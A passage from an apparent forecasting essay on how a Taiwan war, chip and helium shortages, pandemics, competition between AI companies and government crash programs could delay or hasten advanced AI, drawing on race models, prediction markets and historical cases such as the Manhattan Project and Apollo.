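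If customers are leaving OpenAI for Anthropic and Google, the industry's total revenue may still be growing, and OpenAI will probably shrink. If customers are spending less on AI altogether, the neoclouds will fail and the large companies will struggle to justify their 2028 budgets. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results should help show which is happening. For now, flat or falling capital expenditure in 2027 looks unlikely, perhaps one chance in ten, because companies have already signed so many contracts and hold so much cash. For 2028 the chance is perhaps one in four. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered only a depression, but AI spending could stop growing without one.

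## A war over Taiwan, pandemics and other disasters

A war over Taiwan, unlike a stock market crash, could shut down chip factories. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Nearly every advanced AI chip is made there, so a war could cut off the supply of new chips within weeks, far faster than any law or local vote could.

### How much depends on Taiwan

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia. Its Taiwanese factories do nearly all of the world's leading-edge chipmaking and packaging, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). AI chips can't work without packaging, which joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Two of the three main memory makers are South Korean.

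Taiwan's share is smaller by broader measures. In 2022 Taiwan made 69 percent of the most advanced logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data) and South Korea made the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*. That category includes phone processors, some of which Samsung makes for itself.

TSMC is expanding abroad, but about 70 percent of its planned new plants will be in Taiwan. In October 2026 it said it would build 13 advanced chipmaking and packaging plants there over the next few years and five or six elsewhere, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call.

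### What could replace it

Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC's first Arizona plant took about five years to build and is now increasing production. The plant makes 4-nanometer chips, a generation behind those in Nvidia's newest AI products. TSMC expects its second plant to start production in the third quarter of 2027, ahead of schedule, and the third will start receiving its machines in September 2027.

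In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion and 12 plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Before that increase, the research firm TrendForce had forecast that the United States would have over 20 percent of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. President Trump expects the United States to have half of all chipmaking by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* casts doubt on whether the American plants will matter in time, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water.

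Packaging is the weakest point. TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant should be complete before 2029, according to SemiMedia. A war before then could leave few places to package processors made in Arizona, though Intel in New Mexico and a few plants in South Korea could take some of the work.

Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, and Samsung's newest process is producing fewer defective ones than before, according to Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*. Apple has asked both companies about acting as a backup in case China attacks Taiwan, as PhoneArena reported in *Apple is talking to Samsung and Intel*. Moving an AI chip to either of them would take several steps:

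1. Nvidia would have to win factory space from Apple and every other TSMC customer looking for a new supplier.
2. Its engineers would have to adapt the chip's design to the new factory's process.
3. The factory would make new masks (the stencils that print a circuit onto silicon), run test batches and work out why some chips fail.
4. To match TSMC's volume, Samsung and Intel would have to build more factories, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

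Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate of 20 months for other companies to catch up with TSMC, and a forecast from a 2022 discussion that world microprocessor production would stay at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the 15-year forecast predates the Arizona plants. Twenty months looks optimistic for production volume, since TSMC itself needed five years to get a single American plant going. Governments in a hurry could cut that time, so a shortage of two to five years seems more likely than either estimate.

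### Blockade, invasion and destruction

In a blockade, the factories would survive but run short of supplies. The Irish Times' *War games around Taiwan* (2026) describes a "blockade by fire", which could cut off the island while disrupting other countries' trade as little as possible. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel. Natural gas generates 30 to 40 percent of its electricity, and the island stores only a couple of weeks' supply. TSMC uses about 8 percent of Taiwan's power. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that an interruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry replied that the chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

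During a blockade, Taiwan's government would probably give chip factories power before other businesses, so production might continue for some weeks. Finished chips are light enough to leave by air if cargo planes can still fly. A wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips, takes about three months to process, and a power cut can ruin it partway through. A long blockade would therefore delay customers' chips by as long as it lasted, plus several months while the factories restarted.

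An invasion could stop chip production in Taiwan for years even if the factories survived. Yadav and Reason, who studied Taiwan's options, write that ASML's machines might not run properly for even a day without maintenance. China would need help from TSMC's engineers, whose knowledge isn't fully written down, and from foreign suppliers, who would probably refuse. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow up its own factories, because the threat wouldn't deter China and carrying it out would wreck Taiwan's economy. They think quiet sabotage, such as contaminating a machine's mirrors or altering the masks, is more credible. Individual engineers might do this whatever the government decided.

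If missiles or demolition destroyed the factories, only new ones elsewhere could replace the lost supply.

### How long the installed chips would last

Data centers outside Taiwan would keep running. Under the assumptions used earlier for an investment bust, including that chips last five years, companies that received no new chips after 2026 would still have 87 percent of their compute at the end of 2029 and 64 percent at the end of 2030. If chips lasted three years, they would have 64 percent at the end of 2028 and almost nothing a year later. Spare parts would also run short. But for at least two years, the main loss would be growth in compute.

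The supply of new compute wouldn't fall to zero either. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* roughly estimates that American AI companies would receive new compute 12 to 18 times more slowly after an invasion. If a company's compute normally doubles every six months, it adds three times its existing stock in a year. An eighteenth to a twelfth of that would still increase its stock by 17 to 25 percent.

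Gan's model, in which AI takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to outperforming top experts, gives a rough estimate of the delay. The estimate assumes that the chip supply stops completely on the day a company reaches Automated Coder, and that compute later resumes doubling every six months. Researchers keep working with the chips they have, so the delay is shorter than the shortage. The table compares this estimate with one from a simpler rule, that progress is proportional to growth in compute.

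| New chips stop for | Delay if progress tracks compute | Delay in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3.7 months |
| 20 months | 20 months | 10.9 months |
| 10 years | 10 years | 13.7 months |

The last row shows how much the delay depends on AI doing the research. In Gan's model, AI that is already good enough to speed up its own development can finish the path with a fixed stock of chips, and the aging of those chips adds less than a month. Before Automated Coder, when AI helps less, a long shortage would cause a longer delay. A war that began today would hardly affect the AI Futures Project's median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, because the necessary chips are already installed.

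### How likely a war is

Prediction markets and forecasting sites have put the risk of war fairly high. In late 2025 Manifold, a play-money market, gave a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. A copy of another Manifold market, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, gave 32 percent. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a full-scale blockade a 40 percent chance before 2030 and 70 percent before 2035, according to the page for casens's *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (2022). On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the odds of an invasion by the end of 2026 were 9 percent in April, according to *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026) by Project Muninn, an anonymous tracking site.

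The forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) were much less worried. They gave a 1 percent chance of an invasion, blockade or attack on Taiwan's main island in the six months from November 2025.

| Forecast | Event | Chance | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, late 2025 | Invasion before 2030 | 37% | 11% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
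| Polymarket, April 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2026 | 9% | 12% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, November 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack within six months | 1% | 2% |

No attack came in those six months, but that does little to settle the disagreement, because even a 12 percent yearly risk implies a 94 percent chance of no attack in six months. Markets tend to overprice unlikely events because betting against one ties up money for months for a return of a few percent.

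Most experts also expect no invasion soon. In March 2026 US intelligence agencies judged that China had no fixed timeline for an invasion and preferred to gain control of Taiwan without force. The analyst Amanda Hsiao thinks President Xi Jinping's purge of senior generals has ruled out an invasion for at least two years. The Economist Intelligence Unit regards the likelihood of American intervention as the biggest deterrent, according to Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*.

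These arguments apply less to a blockade, which needs fewer troops. For a conflict that stops chip exports, a risk of 3 to 5 percent a year, or 9 to 14 percent over the next three years, seems reasonable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30 percent chance that war delays AI past 2043. That is lower, at just under 2 percent a year, but it counts only wars that cause a long enough delay.

### A war for reasons unrelated to AI

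*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that Xi has long had reasons to attack Taiwan that are unrelated to AI. He is in his seventies and probably wants to take the island in his lifetime, and slower growth and an aging population may weaken China relative to the United States. China's armed forces have also built special landing barges, and 2027, their centenary, is often given as the year by which they want to be ready. The essay objects that forecasters who mention Taiwan usually treat an attack as a reaction to AI. In one scenario it discusses, China blockades the island in 2034, only after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. If AI takes until the 2030s, there are many years in which a war could come first.

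The Council on Foreign Relations article supports this view. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than language models. Its regulators have also considered stopping companies such as Huawei from using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC, which would be an odd policy if the government were planning to seize TSMC's factories.

AI could still add to the danger. Lawfare suggests that if Chinese leaders decided the United States was close to a breakthrough, they might try to slow it down, as Washington has tried to slow China.

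The essay acknowledges that its argument is weaker for people who expect advanced AI soon. If the chance of war is 5 percent a year, the chance of one before February 2027 is less than 1 percent. For someone who expects advanced AI at the start of 2035, the chance that war comes first is about one in three.

### Who would be ahead afterward

The United States would start with a large advantage in installed chips. It had about five times China's share of the computing power in the clusters that Epoch AI counted in 2025. China would lose supplies too, because it buys chips made in Taiwan, both legally and illegally.

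New production would be much more evenly matched. Huawei's projected output for 2027 is 2 percent of Nvidia's in total computing power. If a war cut Nvidia's output 12- to 18-fold and didn't affect Huawei's, Huawei would be making a quarter to a third as much as Nvidia. China could then slowly catch up, unless the American plants grew faster. The American lead would probably last several years, since China would be adding to a much smaller stock of chips.

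A peace settlement could change this more than the fighting would. China might blockade Taiwan or take a few outlying islands, then offer to stop in return for looser export controls or access to TSMC's output. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that American officials who didn't expect much from AI might consider that a minor concession.

War could also speed AI up, because governments spend freely on weapons research. Traders on a small Manifold market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance that this effect would outweigh the loss of chips at 18 percent. Even that may be high, since extra money can't buy chips that no factory is making, and armies would want some of the remaining ones. A government could help its leading company more by giving it its rivals' chips. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned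 ASI?* estimates that this would multiply the leader's compute by 2.5, or about eight months of normal growth. Pooling chips this way could bring forward a milestone that was already close, but the country could do it only once.

### What COVID-19 did to AI

The pandemic that began in 2020 caused a chip shortage. Carmakers cancelled chip orders that spring, expecting sales to collapse. Meanwhile, people working from home bought computers, and chipmakers used the freed factory space to make chips for them. When car sales recovered, carmakers had to wait behind other customers. By one industry estimate, they built 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than they otherwise would have. The average wait for a chip order rose from about three months to more than six.

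Chip factories made more than ever during the shortage, but demand grew even faster. Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so the table lists each under the calendar year it mostly covers.

| Year | World chip sales | TSMC's revenue | Nvidia's data center revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $412 billion | $35 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2020 | $440 billion | $46 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2021 | $556 billion | $57 billion | $10.6 billion |
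| 2022 | $574 billion | $76 billion | $15.0 billion |

Some of Nvidia's growth in 2020 came from buying a networking company, but its data center business still grew fivefold in three years. The worst shortages were of cheap, older chips, such as the ones that control car windows. Factories earned too little from these chips to justify expanding.

Training compute kept growing too. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. That is a 63-fold increase, or 4.3-fold a year, close to the long-term trend of fivefold a year. Private investment in AI companies more than doubled in 2021, then fell by about a quarter in 2022, when interest rates rose. The pandemic may have sped AI up slightly, because governments supported the economy with low interest rates and remote work raised demand for cloud computing.

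COVID-19 is a poor guide to the effects of a war over Taiwan, because Taiwan had few cases in 2020 and its factories kept running. The pandemic does show that AI chip production can hold up in a general shortage, since buyers of AI chips can outbid almost everyone else. Earthquakes have also done little harm to Taiwan's chip production so far. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in April 2024, the strongest to hit Taiwan in 25 years, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours.

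### The gas and helium shock of 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, which cut off about 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas supply and a third of its helium. Natural gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 percent. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and keep other gases away from them.

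Taiwan was vulnerable because its chipmakers had bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. China also temporarily banned helium exports. By July the United States had become the main helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

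In November about 30 percent of the world's helium was still unavailable, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). The US government had added helium to its list of critical materials in October (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026).

The shock raised prices for chipmakers and left them scrambling for new suppliers, but there is no sign that it cut their output of AI chips. TSMC made a record profit in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026), and raised its forecast of revenue growth for 2026 to about 44 percent. Epoch AI had predicted in April that chipmakers would cope. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, around 3 percent of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production.

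High profits help a chipmaker buy supplies only while those supplies can be delivered. TSMC could buy American helium because ships could still reach Taiwan, but a blockade might stop them.

### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to estimate the chance, by 2100, of catastrophes that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. For nuclear war, the specialists' median estimate was 8 percent and the superforecasters' was 4 percent. For an engineered disease, the medians were 3 and 0.8 percent. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the nuclear estimates imply a chance of only 0.5 to 1 percent per decade. Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe.

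One or two nuclear weapons exploding far from any chip factory might delay AI by no more than a recession would. A large nuclear exchange would be far worse. Climate and food researchers led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than 5 billion people. No country can make advanced chips alone, and several countries that supply the machines and chemicals would be likely targets.

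There is little historical evidence about recovery on that scale. Hiroshima regained its prewar population in about 13 years, but the rest of Japan helped it rebuild. Some installed chips might survive a nuclear war, but they would be of little use without a working electricity grid, and survivors would have more urgent needs.

An engineered pandemic would leave buildings and machines intact, so its effect would depend on how many people died and whether the others dared to go to work. COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent of the world's population, and offices could close while factories stayed open. A disease that killed a tenth of those it infected might empty power stations and chip plants for months. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason studied it, but it would struggle to replace even a few hundred of its most experienced engineers.

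Most of these events would delay AI by months or a few years, and forecasters can add those delays to their timelines. After a collapse of civilization, however, past trends in compute and research would no longer help predict when advanced AI will arrive. A 1 percent chance of a collapse that sets AI back by 100 years adds one year to the mean arrival date and almost nothing to the median. Forecasters who want the mean to be useful should leave such a collapse out of it and state its probability separately.

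## Competition between companies and between states

Wars and lawsuits tend to delay advanced AI, but competition probably speeds it up. A company that expects a rival to overtake it has reason to spend more, release sooner and test less, while a cautious developer with the same technology and no rivals could take its time. The best-known example is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Guesses about how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of that release range from one week to about four months.

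### How companies responded to ChatGPT

A million people used ChatGPT within five days of its release. Google declared a "code red", Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, and China's technology companies rushed to build their own chatbots, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*.

The American companies already had much of the technology. A New York Times investigation, quoted by the blog New Savanna (2023), found that fears of misbehaving chatbots and legal trouble had slowed them. Those fears mattered much less after ChatGPT came out.

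| Company | What it had before ChatGPT | What it released afterward | Weeks after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A stake in OpenAI | Bing chatbot | 10 |
| Meta | Galactica, a science model it withdrew after three days | Llama, for researchers | 12 |
| Anthropic | An early Claude, which it kept for safety research | Claude | 15 |
| Google | LaMDA, a chatbot it had announced in May 2021 | Bard | 16 |

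Google kept LaMDA from the general public for 18 months before ChatGPT's release, then opened Bard to users within four months after it. This is strong evidence that rivalry moved release dates, but weaker evidence about how fast the technology itself advanced.

Releases also came closer together. OpenAI took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. The later steps were much smaller, so the shorter intervals exaggerate how much progress sped up. The faster growth in time horizons that METR measured is better evidence of acceleration, but it began in 2024 and could reflect the money that ChatGPT attracted or the arrival of reasoning models that year.

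### What happened to spending

The boom in capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies started more slowly than analysts often suggest, according to the yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Analysts often date the boom to ChatGPT, and John Dinsdale of Synergy Research told CIO Dive that spending had "ballooned" since then. The last column below shows what spending would have been if it had kept growing by 28 percent a year, as it did from 2020 to 2022.

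| Year | Capital expenditure | On the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion | $204 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $261 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $334 billion |
| 2026, expected | $777 billion | $427 billion |

Spending did not rise above its old trend until 2025. Before that, the companies mostly shifted money to AI within their existing budgets. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fitzgerald calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

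The earlier trend allows only a rough estimate of what the boom added, because it covers the pandemic, when cloud companies grew unusually fast and Amazon built many warehouses. As in the estimate for an investment bust, each dollar buys 40 percent more compute each year. If spending had stayed on the old trend, with the same share going to AI, installed compute at the end of 2026 would be 29 percent lower, or about five months behind. If AI's share had also been half as large, compute would be about 14 months behind.

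Without rivalry, research would lag less than compute, since it also depends on people and ideas. Rivalry does not explain the whole boom, because much of the recent spending responds to demand from paying customers.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that ChatGPT's release mattered because people had badly underestimated language models. He thought they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He estimated that advanced AI would have arrived only one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. A commenter who gave more weight to the resulting race between Google and Microsoft guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

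If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have had the same effect, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most the 15 weeks between the two releases. The estimate is larger for OpenAI as a whole, since it also made GPT-4. Without OpenAI, the boom would not have started until Google or Anthropic released a chatbot, and neither was in a hurry. Nobody knows how long that would have taken, but a delay of a year or more is plausible.

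OpenAI knew that its releases could speed up rivals. Before launching GPT-4, it asked forecasters what would reduce this effect, and they suggested waiting another six months and publicizing it less. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, on the same day Anthropic released Claude.

### The basic race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a model to show how a race can lead developers to give up safety even if they all fear a disaster.

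1. Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
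5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is that the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. Setting the gain equal to the cost, ε/*n*, gives

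*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1. An *e* of 1 means that teams consider losing as bad as a disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

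Knowing rivals' ability makes the race more dangerous here because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But if teams know only their own ability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then likely to be highly skilled and has little need to take risks. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that teams may also learn that they are far apart and compete less.

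The model doesn't include time, so it can explain why companies test less but not how many months they save by doing so. Its teams also choose their safety level only once and can't react to one another.

### What the 2026 models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the timing of the race between AI companies. As AI advances from Automated Coder to outperforming top experts, each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. If there are three companies, one that slows down alone removes at most a third of the danger and reduces its chance of winning the market. Each racing company would therefore need 33 times as much risk reduction to accept a month's delay as the three would if they decided together.

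| Who decides | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the path | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five rivals | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three rivals | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two rivals | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The difference between 18 and 69 months is the largest estimate of rivalry's effect, but it is not a measurement. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's example, then adjusted the strength of the contest until three rivals raced at that speed. Companies would agree to take 69 months if they believed the danger was that great, but would agree on a much faster pace if they thought it was slight. A developer that halved its research share would take about 22 months, only four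 months longer than the racing companies.

In Gan's model, some safety rules could also speed AI up. If every company had to use a quarter of its compute for safety, hurrying would be less dangerous, so racing companies would raise the share they use for research to 75 percent and finish in about 16 months. This result assumes that companies can take the extra compute from their customers without losing anything, which real companies couldn't do.

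*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources and each split their share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn expect rivals to slow down if one firm convincingly commits to going slower. Gan finds that rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and that in the main example they would not react to a small slowdown.

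*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can watch each other and respond, but can't restart once they stop. If the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does, so stopping depends on trust. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but only up to a definite limit. If they find out after a long delay, they may race until disaster strikes.

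*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. When risk is low, the firms only race. When risk is intermediate, either racing or pacing can be sustained, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When risk is high, only pacing can be sustained. Pacing is harder when firms can hide their best models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. Openness therefore helps in this model, whereas it often hurts in the 2013 model. The difference is that firms here can respond to a rival's restraint with their own.

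Company leaders describe something like the intermediate case. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal.

### Evidence from testing and release dates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. OpenAI's record is consistent with that warning. It spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 after training it. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed testing of GPT-4o into a week, and in 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which probably explains part of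 the reduction.

Cutting six months of testing to one week brings public release forward by almost six months. It speeds up research much less, because a company's own staff can use the model before customers do.

Falling behind seems to matter more than competition in general. In December 2025 Altman declared a code red after Google's Gemini 3 did well, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. One person told Fortune (2025) that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, it would basically kill OpenAI's business of selling model access to developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that volunteers chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. A game among volunteers is weak evidence about companies, and companies sometimes accept delays despite competition, as they did in the 2026 pauses.

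### Rivals also waste effort

Competing companies repeat one another's work because each trains its own models on much of the same public text, runs many of the same failed experiments and keeps the results secret. They also split the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, five cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and frontier developers used less than half of the total.

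Under Gan's equations, three equal companies that merged and still spent half their compute on research would finish the 18-month path in about 12.5 months. They could spend as little as a sixth on research and still finish in 18 months. A single developer would therefore be slower only if it spent less than a sixth of its compute on research or attracted less than a third of the investment.

Less competition could reduce investment, because investors provide much of the money in the hope of backing the winner. Rivals also try different methods, and when one succeeds, the others learn what works. Competition can even reduce duplication, as it did in April 2023, when Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

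Some companies prefer to let a rival go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a competitor's experience. Google benefited a little in this way from its caution before ChatGPT, because OpenAI's release showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes.

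### Races that begin by mistake

A government can also race against a rival that is much further behind than the government thinks. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies thought it might have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". Satellite photographs then showed that the gap barely existed, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four.

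The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, and the mistaken belief helped start an arms race. The Soviet Union expanded its own force, and by 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, said in 1967 that with better information the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that the contest with China is not really a race and is not worth running. The paper points out that President Trump repealed reporting rules for AI companies as one of his first acts in office, and that his administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race". In May 2026, Trump also postponed his order on vetting models because he was concerned about America's lead. So far, rivalry between the two countries has probably sped up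 American AI more by discouraging rules than by adding money or chips.

The missile gap is only a partial parallel, because Chinese models really are just months behind American ones. American officials could still misjudge what China's government is trying to build, and act on that mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. If Chinese leaders read American plans for victory as a threat, they could respond by spending more, which would seem to prove the Americans right. American officials settled the missile question by counting launch sites in satellite images, but such images can't show how good an unreleased model is.

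## Government crash programs, from the Manhattan Project to AI

The fear of Soviet rockets that led to belief in a missile gap also led the United States to send astronauts to the Moon. A government that thinks a rival is about to win can relax its rules, but it can also start a crash program, in which it sets a single goal with a deadline and spends far more than usual to reach it. The extra money mostly pays for work on several steps at once, including some that will turn out to be useless. People who want a "Manhattan Project for AI" hope that this method would bring advanced AI forward by years.

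### The Manhattan Project

By 1939 physicists knew that a uranium nucleus could split and release energy, and many suspected that a bomb was possible. Nobody had built a reactor or made more than specks of the two materials that could fuel a bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium. President Roosevelt gave the bomb project tentative approval in January 1942. He gave final approval that December, the same month Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago first ran a reactor. The first test, of a plutonium bomb, took place in July 1945.

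The managers didn't know which fuel they could produce in time, so they pursued both, building uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium reactors in Washington State. They tried three ways of enriching uranium. They also broke ground on the Washington site in March 1943, eight months before a smaller pilot reactor first ran. The duplication helped in 1944, when physicists found that plutonium would not work in the simpler of two bomb designs. A small team had already been studying the other design for a year, and the Los Alamos laboratory switched most of its effort to it within weeks.

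Officials first expected the Manhattan Project to cost about $148 million, but it cost $2.2 billion, with spending reaching 0.4 percent of GDP in the peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the army what amounted to a blank check without knowing what it was for.

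Britain's bomb program gives a rough idea of how much time the Manhattan Project saved. The British government decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. Some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and a country starting in peacetime without that knowledge would have needed longer, so the Manhattan Project probably brought the first bomb forward by 5 to 10 years. The threat that justified the rush was weaker than it looked, because by 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb before the war ended.

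### Apollo

When President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had put one person in space, for 15 minutes. But NASA's engineers were already developing large rockets and the engine that would later lift the Moon rocket. The main unknowns were whether two spacecraft could meet and dock in orbit and whether people could work in space for more than a week.

NASA flew the Gemini missions in 1965 and 1966 to answer those questions while contractors built the Apollo spacecraft. It also tested all three stages of the Moon rocket together on the first flight instead of adding one at a time. The haste contributed to a fire during a ground test in January 1967 that killed three astronauts and stopped crewed flights for about 20 months. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

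Apollo cost $19.4 billion in total, and its spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, as the Manhattan Project's did. NASA's 1959 plan put a Moon landing some time after 1970. Without Kennedy's deadline, the landing might have come five or ten years later, or never. Nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972, which suggests there was little reason to go except to get there first.

### Operation Warp Speed

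The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its program for COVID-19 vaccines, in May 2020 and had committed about $18 billion to it by that autumn, a little under 0.1 percent of GDP. Much of the science was ready, because researchers had spent years on vaccines against related coronaviruses and knew which part of the virus to target. Moderna had begun testing its vaccine on people in March.

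The program backed six vaccines using three different technologies. Its most important decision was to pay for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. A company normally waits for trial results before it builds a production line, because most vaccines fail. The government took on that financial risk, but companies still had to complete the trials.

Regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's a week later. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Warp Speed explains at most part of that difference. Pfizer, which finished first, took no U.S. government money for research, only an order for 100 million doses. The trials also produced answers quickly because infections were so common. The program's main effect was probably to increase the number of doses available in the first half of 2021, which might otherwise have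 taken another 6 to 12 months to produce.

### Two AI programs that fell short

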